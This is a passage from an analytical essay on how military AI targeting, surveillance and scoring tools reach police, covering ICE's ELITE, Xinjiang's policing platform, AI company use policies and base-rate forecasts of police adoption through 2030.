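Both systems help a person choose from far more candidates than anyone could examine, and the reviewer may come to trust either one too much. But an officer who reaches the wrong door can discover the mistake by talking to someone, and a person under arrest can see a lawyer or a judge, while a strike allows no such correction. An armed raid can still turn deadly, but ELITE does not choose or operate a weapon. Even the robot that killed the Dallas gunman in 2016 was under direct police control.

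Legal protections on the civilian side are also less certain than they look. A federal law on matching records between agencies can require the government to notify people and let them check the data before acting against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no sign that ICE had done this for ELITE, but they couldn't establish that the law applies to it.

### The police platform in Xinjiang

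China has gone much further in letting software select people for detention. In Xinjiang, a northwestern region where many Uyghurs and other Muslims live, police introduced the Integrated Joint Operations Platform around 2016. It combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and flags people for officers to investigate.

For its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch obtained the platform's phone app and had a security company reverse-engineer it. The app directed officers to investigate people for behavior that was mostly legal, such as using unusually large amounts of electricity, avoiding their front door or having any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, on their phones.

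According to leaked police documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Police sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training", the government's term for the detention camps, and criminally detained another 706. The Chinese government dismissed the documents as fabrications and has described the camps as vocational schools that prevented terrorism.

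A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform. Human Rights Watch also traced the design to a military doctrine of linking sensors, databases and command posts so that commanders can act on the same information. Chinese officers had studied how American forces did this in the wars of the 1990s. The transfer to the police consisted mainly of a contractor and a way of building systems, so the lag cannot be dated from a single device's first use in the field.

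ELITE and the Xinjiang platform both select targets, but they operate under very different laws. American courts can order ICE to release someone, and reporters have been able to publish the user guide and officers' testimony. The Xinjiang police faced no comparable check and could detain people for conduct that was not a crime.

### Dates for the AI tools

The table covers technologies with at least an approximate date for police use. ELITE has no row of its own because it combines data fusion with scoring. "Self-steering drones" means small drones that use cameras to avoid obstacles, because larger military drones could follow a programmed route long before these appeared.

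| Technology | Military field use | First police use | First-use lag | Spread | Spread lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License plate readers | Not established | Britain, after development in the mid-1970s | Probably negative | By 2014 in the United States | Not established |
| AI video analysis | By 2017 | By 2012 | About −5 years | Not established | Not established |
| Self-steering drones | By 2022 | By 2020 | About −2 years, possibly 0 | Not established | Not established |
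| Data fusion software | About 2008 | By 2012 | At most about 4 years | Not established | Not established |
| Software that scores people | By 2023, possibly 2012 | 2012 or 2013 | −11 to 1 year | Not established | Not established |

The range in the last row is wide because of secrecy on the military side. The later date is for Lavender's use in the war that began in October 2023. Leaked slides from 2012 describe an American intelligence program that scored phone users in Pakistan by how closely they resembled known al-Qaeda couriers, but the slides do not show whether anyone acted on the scores. If nobody did, police were first by about a decade.

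### What AI companies allow

A manufacturer of armored trucks has little control over how police use them, but the company behind a language model usually runs it on its own or a partner's servers and requires customers to accept its terms of use. Those terms could slow or prevent a transfer to police, though companies have changed them often.

Recent changes to AI companies' policies have mostly made military use easier. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 promise, made after the Maven protests, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

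Some companies specifically restrict police use of their AI. Amazon stopped selling its facial recognition software to police in 2020, and Microsoft forbids American police departments to use its OpenAI service for facial recognition. OpenAI's policies also prohibit using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. Outsiders often can't tell whether an agency is complying. DHS discloses that ELITE uses commercially available language models, for instance, but its inventory entry doesn't name them.

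The largest dispute of 2026 was between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic allowed the military to use it for intelligence and planning, with two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. The Pentagon denied planning either and argued that the law, rather than a supplier, should set the limits.

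Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to remove the exceptions in a statement on February 26. He argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A use can therefore be lawful mainly because the law was written before anyone could do it on a large scale.

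The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked both measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

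OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It accepted all lawful uses but described limits similar to Anthropic's, and after criticism it added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Critics doubted that the new wording would restrict much if the government could decide what counted as surveillance. Both disputes concerned military contracts, so neither settled what a police department may do with a product that contains a language model.

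In 2020 Palantir avoided certain contracts with ICE's deportation branch because of the risk of "disproportionate immigration enforcement", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of a letter from New York City's comptroller. By 2025 the company was building ImmigrationOS for that branch. In November 2026 its CEO, Alex Karp, agreed with Trump that the deportation campaign had gone too far, according to Raw Story's *CEO who powered ICE's technology now says Trump's deportations went too far* (2026).

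## Whether the historical lags can forecast AI

The argument for forecasting AI from the older cases is short:

1. Military technologies that reached American police did so after a typical lag, with a median of about nine years.
2. Military AI resembles those technologies in the ways that determined how long they took.
3. Police will therefore adopt each military use of AI about nine years after soldiers do, and most likely after six to 18 years.

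The first premise is roughly true, although it depends on 15 cases that mostly became known because someone wrote about them. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) criticizes earlier work on stock returns for a similar weakness, since researchers who choose comparison cases by judgment tend to pick the ones that come to mind easily. Most of the disagreement, though, is about the second premise.

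### The case for using past lags

Much of what slows police adoption has little to do with the technology itself. A chief who wants AI software still needs money, a contract, trained officers and sometimes the approval of a council or a judge. Police were slow to adopt simpler inventions too. *Police Tech*, a report by the think tank ITIF, quotes the 1967 crime commission's view that more departments could have been as well equipped 30 or 40 years earlier as they were in 1967.

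There is also fairly good evidence that base rates improve forecasts. In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster collects comparable past cases, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new case in that distribution. As *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) explains, the forecaster does not try to predict the particular events that will affect the new project. Planners use the method mainly for construction, where estimates tend to be too optimistic.

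Britain made the method mandatory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 107 major projects and found that the average British overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Britain also beat its target for completing projects within budget by 12%, while the United States, which had not adopted the method, fell short by 17%. The method adds a contingency to each budget, so overruns would shrink even if projects cost as much as before. The smaller overruns therefore show that estimates became more accurate, but not that taxpayers saved money. The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because the government no longer had the older project records, so Park took the 38% from an earlier Treasury review.

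*Practical application and empirical evaluation of reference class forecasting for project management* compared the method with the usual alternatives on real projects and found that it performed best for both schedules and costs. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a case study of budgeting with the method, is more skeptical. It argues that trying to remove bias is futile because nobody can produce an unbiased estimate.

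Base rates seem to help with world events too. In a four-year forecasting tournament on questions of interest to US intelligence agencies, volunteers given up to an hour of training in probability, including base rates, were 6% to 12% more accurate than untrained volunteers. Forecasts also tended to be better when volunteers explained them by citing comparable cases, but this may be because more careful people were more likely to look for such cases.

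None of this shows that 15 police technologies are enough. Dates of adoption are especially hard to forecast. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, had experts check 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The average score was 0.76 out of 1, with 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for technologies with physical effects. But a prediction counted as correct if a working system existed or was on sale anywhere in the world. They deliberately didn't score how widely the technology had been fielded, because that depends on wars and politics. They also cite an earlier study that did test dates, in which only 14% of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded.

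### How AI differs from the older technologies

The most obvious difference is that software has no surplus stage. The Army had to finish with its mine-resistant trucks before a sheriff could have one, but it can keep using a program while police use a copy. The surplus stage has little effect on the historical median, however, because only two of the 14 completed cases reached police as surplus. Removing both leaves the median completed lag at 8.5 years.

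A larger difference is that one company can sell to the military and the police at the same time, as Palantir and Skydio already do. Neither needs someone like Ross McNutt to build a cheaper version for police.

Companies can also add functions to equipment that a department already owns. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024) cites estimates of $15,000 to $20,000 for a new license plate reader and as little as $50 per camera for software that reads plates on existing cameras. A purchase that small may never come before a city council. Biometric Update's *Police drone programs raise questions about use of AI, facial recognition* similarly reports that departments are connecting drones to larger surveillance systems before they have rules on facial recognition or on how long to keep the data.

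Some tools reach officers without a purchase. Clearview AI, whose software searches billions of pictures taken from social media, offered police free trials. Tuccille (2021) reports that more agencies had used it than previously disclosed, sometimes without authorization. Police employees can now write software themselves, too. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) describes a deputy who spent two weekends building a program that transcribes interviews. The agency now uses it in investigations and expects it to cost less than $100,000 a year.

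Much of the technology police use began with civilians. By 2021, nearly one in ten American police departments had an arrangement to request video from customers of Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, according to ITIF. Those departments gained access to a large network of cameras without buying any, and no army had used the network first.

Because of these differences, the second premise fails for most AI surveillance. It holds better for tools that depend on special hardware or a secret military program, and for weapons, where law and public opposition have mattered more than supply.

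### When the lag is zero or undefined

If a company sends the same update to an army and a police department on the same day, the first-use lag is zero. This could look like a fast transfer, although neither customer got the technology from the other. If the armed forces never used a tool, or kept their use secret, researchers cannot calculate a lag.

Language models also have so many uses that it can be unclear whether two organizations have the same technology. An army might use a model to plan strikes while an immigration agency uses the same one to summarize tips. Whether they share a technology depends on whether one counts models or tasks. Armored trucks rarely raise this question because police and soldiers both use them to move people under fire.

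Of the five AI tools with at least rough dates, only data fusion software clearly reached soldiers before police. Most of the others probably have lags of zero or less, which is outside the range of the older cases. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which generally favors forecasting from past cases, concedes that the approach may miss outcomes with no historical precedent. A forecaster could allow for negative lags by adding police-first technologies to the reference class. But the result would describe how police get technology in general, and military use would no longer give much warning of police use.

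### First use and routine use

A defender of using the historical lags to forecast AI can reply that AI may shorten the time to first use without shortening the time to lawful, routine use. First use takes only one officer with a free trial, but routine use requires a budget, training and a policy, which still take years.

License plate readers fit this reply well. The Congressional Research Service dates their first American use to the Border Patrol in the late 1990s, with police departments following in the 2000s. In 2013 only 17% of local departments had them, according to Security Magazine. By 2020 every department serving more than a million people had them. Plate readers therefore took roughly two decades to reach all of the largest departments, even though the technology worked and the police wanted it.

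The National Policing Institute found a similar gap when it brought together leaders from 13 agencies, mostly on the West Coast, in April 2026. It reports that 83% of the agencies had formally deployed an AI tool but 44% had provided no AI training. Neither percentage matches a whole number out of 13, so the Institute probably counted people instead of agencies. Participants also said that officers were using AI without approval. Microsoft, which hosted the meeting, said that 57% of public agencies worldwide were running several trial projects, but only 12% had moved them into regular operation.

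National programs may shorten this stage in other countries. In June 2026 the British government opened PoliceAI, which has £75 million over three years to test AI and spread it across all 43 police forces in England and Wales, while American departments have no equivalent center.

The reply is weak on the word "lawful", because police can make a tool routine long before anyone settles the rules, as they did with cell-site simulators. Cris Moore, a computer scientist quoted in Kiowa County Press' *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, says police have adopted technologically created evidence so quickly that the legal community has a hard time keeping up. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) likewise describes AI spreading faster than public rules. Legislators who wait until use is routine may therefore act too late, although slow purchasing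 gives them some time after the first department starts.

### A test on the recent past

The historical lags can be tested on AI tools whose outcomes are now known. Suppose that in December 2017, when Project Maven's video software reached the field, a forecaster had used these lags to estimate the chance that American police would be using AI video analysis by the end of 2026. All 14 completed transfers had already happened, so the forecaster would have had the same cases to work from. An estimated 47% of technologies had not reached police after nine years, so the forecast would have been 53%.

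Police do use AI video analysis, so the forecast was slightly better than a 50% guess. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened. Lower scores are better. This forecast scored 0.22, while a 50% guess would have scored 0.25.

The score doesn't capture a much bigger error. New York's police had software that flagged unattended bags by 2012, about five years before Maven. None of the older lags was shorter than four years, and the rule for the next case gives only a 1 in 16 chance (about 6%) of a lag below the shortest one. A forecaster using that rule when Maven began would have expected police to get such software years later, when New York's police already had it.

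Flagging a bag is much simpler than Maven's task, so one might count only neural networks that label many kinds of object in video. Police certainly had those by 2026, which makes the lag at most nine years. The forecast looks better under this narrower definition because nine years matches the historical median, but police may have started using such networks years earlier, which would make the lag shorter.

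The table repeats the calculation for AI selection of targets. Each percentage is the share of older technologies that had reached police after the same number of years. Federal agencies again count as police.

| What the software does | Military start | Years to 2026 | Predicted chance of police use by 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores people, counting from Lavender | 2023 | 3 | About 6% or less | Police were doing it by 2013 |
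| Scores people, counting from the program in the leaked 2012 slides | 2012 | 14 | 80% | Police were doing it by 2013 |
| Proposes targets on a map, counting from reported airstrikes | 2024 | 2 | About 6% or less | ICE was doing it by 2025 |
| Proposes targets on a map, counting from Maven's arrival in the field | 2017 | 9 | 53% | ICE was doing it by 2025 |
| Ranks places by expected crime | No field use known | None | No forecast possible | New York's police were doing it by 2013 |
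| Releases force without a person's decision | Disputed | None | No forecast possible | No known American police use |

For software that selects people, the forecast ranges from about 6% to 80%, depending mostly on which military program one counts from. The outcome is the same in all four rows, so the choice of start date affected the forecast more than any evidence from the older technologies could.

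The last row needs its own definition because it covers a different act. A land mine releases force without anyone deciding to harm a particular person, and armies have used mines for more than a century. If the definition includes mines, the first military use is so early that the forecast is nearly useless. If it requires software that recognizes and chooses a person, the date of first military use is disputed, and there is no known police case to compare it with.

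### Three forecasts for the end of 2030

A forecast is more useful if someone can later show that it was wrong. For police technology, the obvious source to check against is the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *2024 Law Enforcement Management and Administrative Statistics (LEMAS) Survey* (2024). It asks whether departments regularly use facial recognition or license plate readers, and whether they use data for predictive policing, which it defines as predicting where crime will occur. Its technology section has no questions about AI video analysis or software that ranks people.

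LEMAS results are also slow to appear. The Bureau published the technology results for 2020 in November 2023. If it keeps to a four-year schedule, the next survey will describe the end of 2028, and the results may not appear until 2031. To check a forecast by the end of 2030, researchers would probably have to ask a sample of departments the same questions themselves. Public records requests to the 45 largest departments would cover almost a third of local officers.

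Forecasters also have to decide how much to adjust for the speed of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that most had been too slow. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. They are known for starting from base rates, so their error is a reason for caution about relying on the past when a trend has accelerated.

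Forecasts of AI use were more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. They also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Todd's results therefore justify a large adjustment to forecasts of what police software will be able to do by 2030, but only a modest one to forecasts of how many departments will use it.

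The ranges in the table are judgments. Each of the first two should have about an 80% chance of containing the true figure, and the third is a range for a probability.

| Question for the end of 2030 | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of local officers in departments that regularly use facial recognition | 55% | 35% to 75% |
| Share of local officers in departments that use software to rank named people for a stop, arrest or raid | 15% | 5% to 35% |
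| Chance that an American police agency will have used AI that released force against a person without an officer's decision | 1% | 0.3% to 3% |

**Facial recognition.** Soldiers first had automatic face matching sometime between 2001 and 2007, so 23 to 29 years will have passed by 2030. Only about 20% of the older technologies had reached a quarter of local officers after that long. The estimate for facial recognition is much higher because large departments tend to adopt surveillance software first. In 2014, 70% of large agencies and 20% of smaller ones had plate readers. If "large" means 100 or more officers, the agencies with plate readers employed about half of all officers.

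In an undated survey of Police Magazine readers, 13% of respondents said their agencies used facial recognition. If the same share of departments used it, and it was as concentrated in large departments as plate readers were, those departments employed roughly 30% of officers. The respondents were not a random sample, so 30% is a weak starting point. The estimate of 55% allows for growth since the survey and for ICE's plan to give a face-matching app to local police. City bans and departments that search through another agency without reporting it could keep the figure lower.

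The forecast about ranking people for arrest covers software that scores or orders named people, if officers use the result to choose whom to pursue. A plain list of warrants doesn't count, and neither does a face match, which only identifies someone. Use by ICE doesn't count because the question is about local departments.

The historical lags don't help much here, because some police departments were already scoring people more than a decade ago. The central estimate assumes that about a third of officers in the 45 largest departments, and about 6% elsewhere, will work for a department that uses software to score people. It allows for companies adding ranking to products that police already have. Staff shortages could also create demand. In a Police1 survey cited by Axios, about 75% of officers said understaffing had delayed their backup in emergencies.

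The track record of these tools lowers the estimate. Chicago dropped its list of people in 2019, and ITIF describes a review of crime-prediction research in which most of the positive results came from predicting places, not people. If departments don't disclose their software, a records search would also find too little of it.

**Releasing force.** The closest historical case is the armed drone. No American police department was known to have used one in the 24 years to the end of 2025. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the probability of an event that has not yet happened, gives a 5 in 30 chance, or about 17%, that a department would do so in the following five years. That is probably too high even for a drone that an officer controls, because the rule does not account for federal restrictions or the public reaction to Axon's Taser drone and San Francisco's robot policy.

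The forecast also requires the software to make the final decision to fire, which is much less likely. A drone that finds and follows a person by itself would not count if an officer approves each shot. The forecast does include less-lethal weapons, which raises the chance a little.
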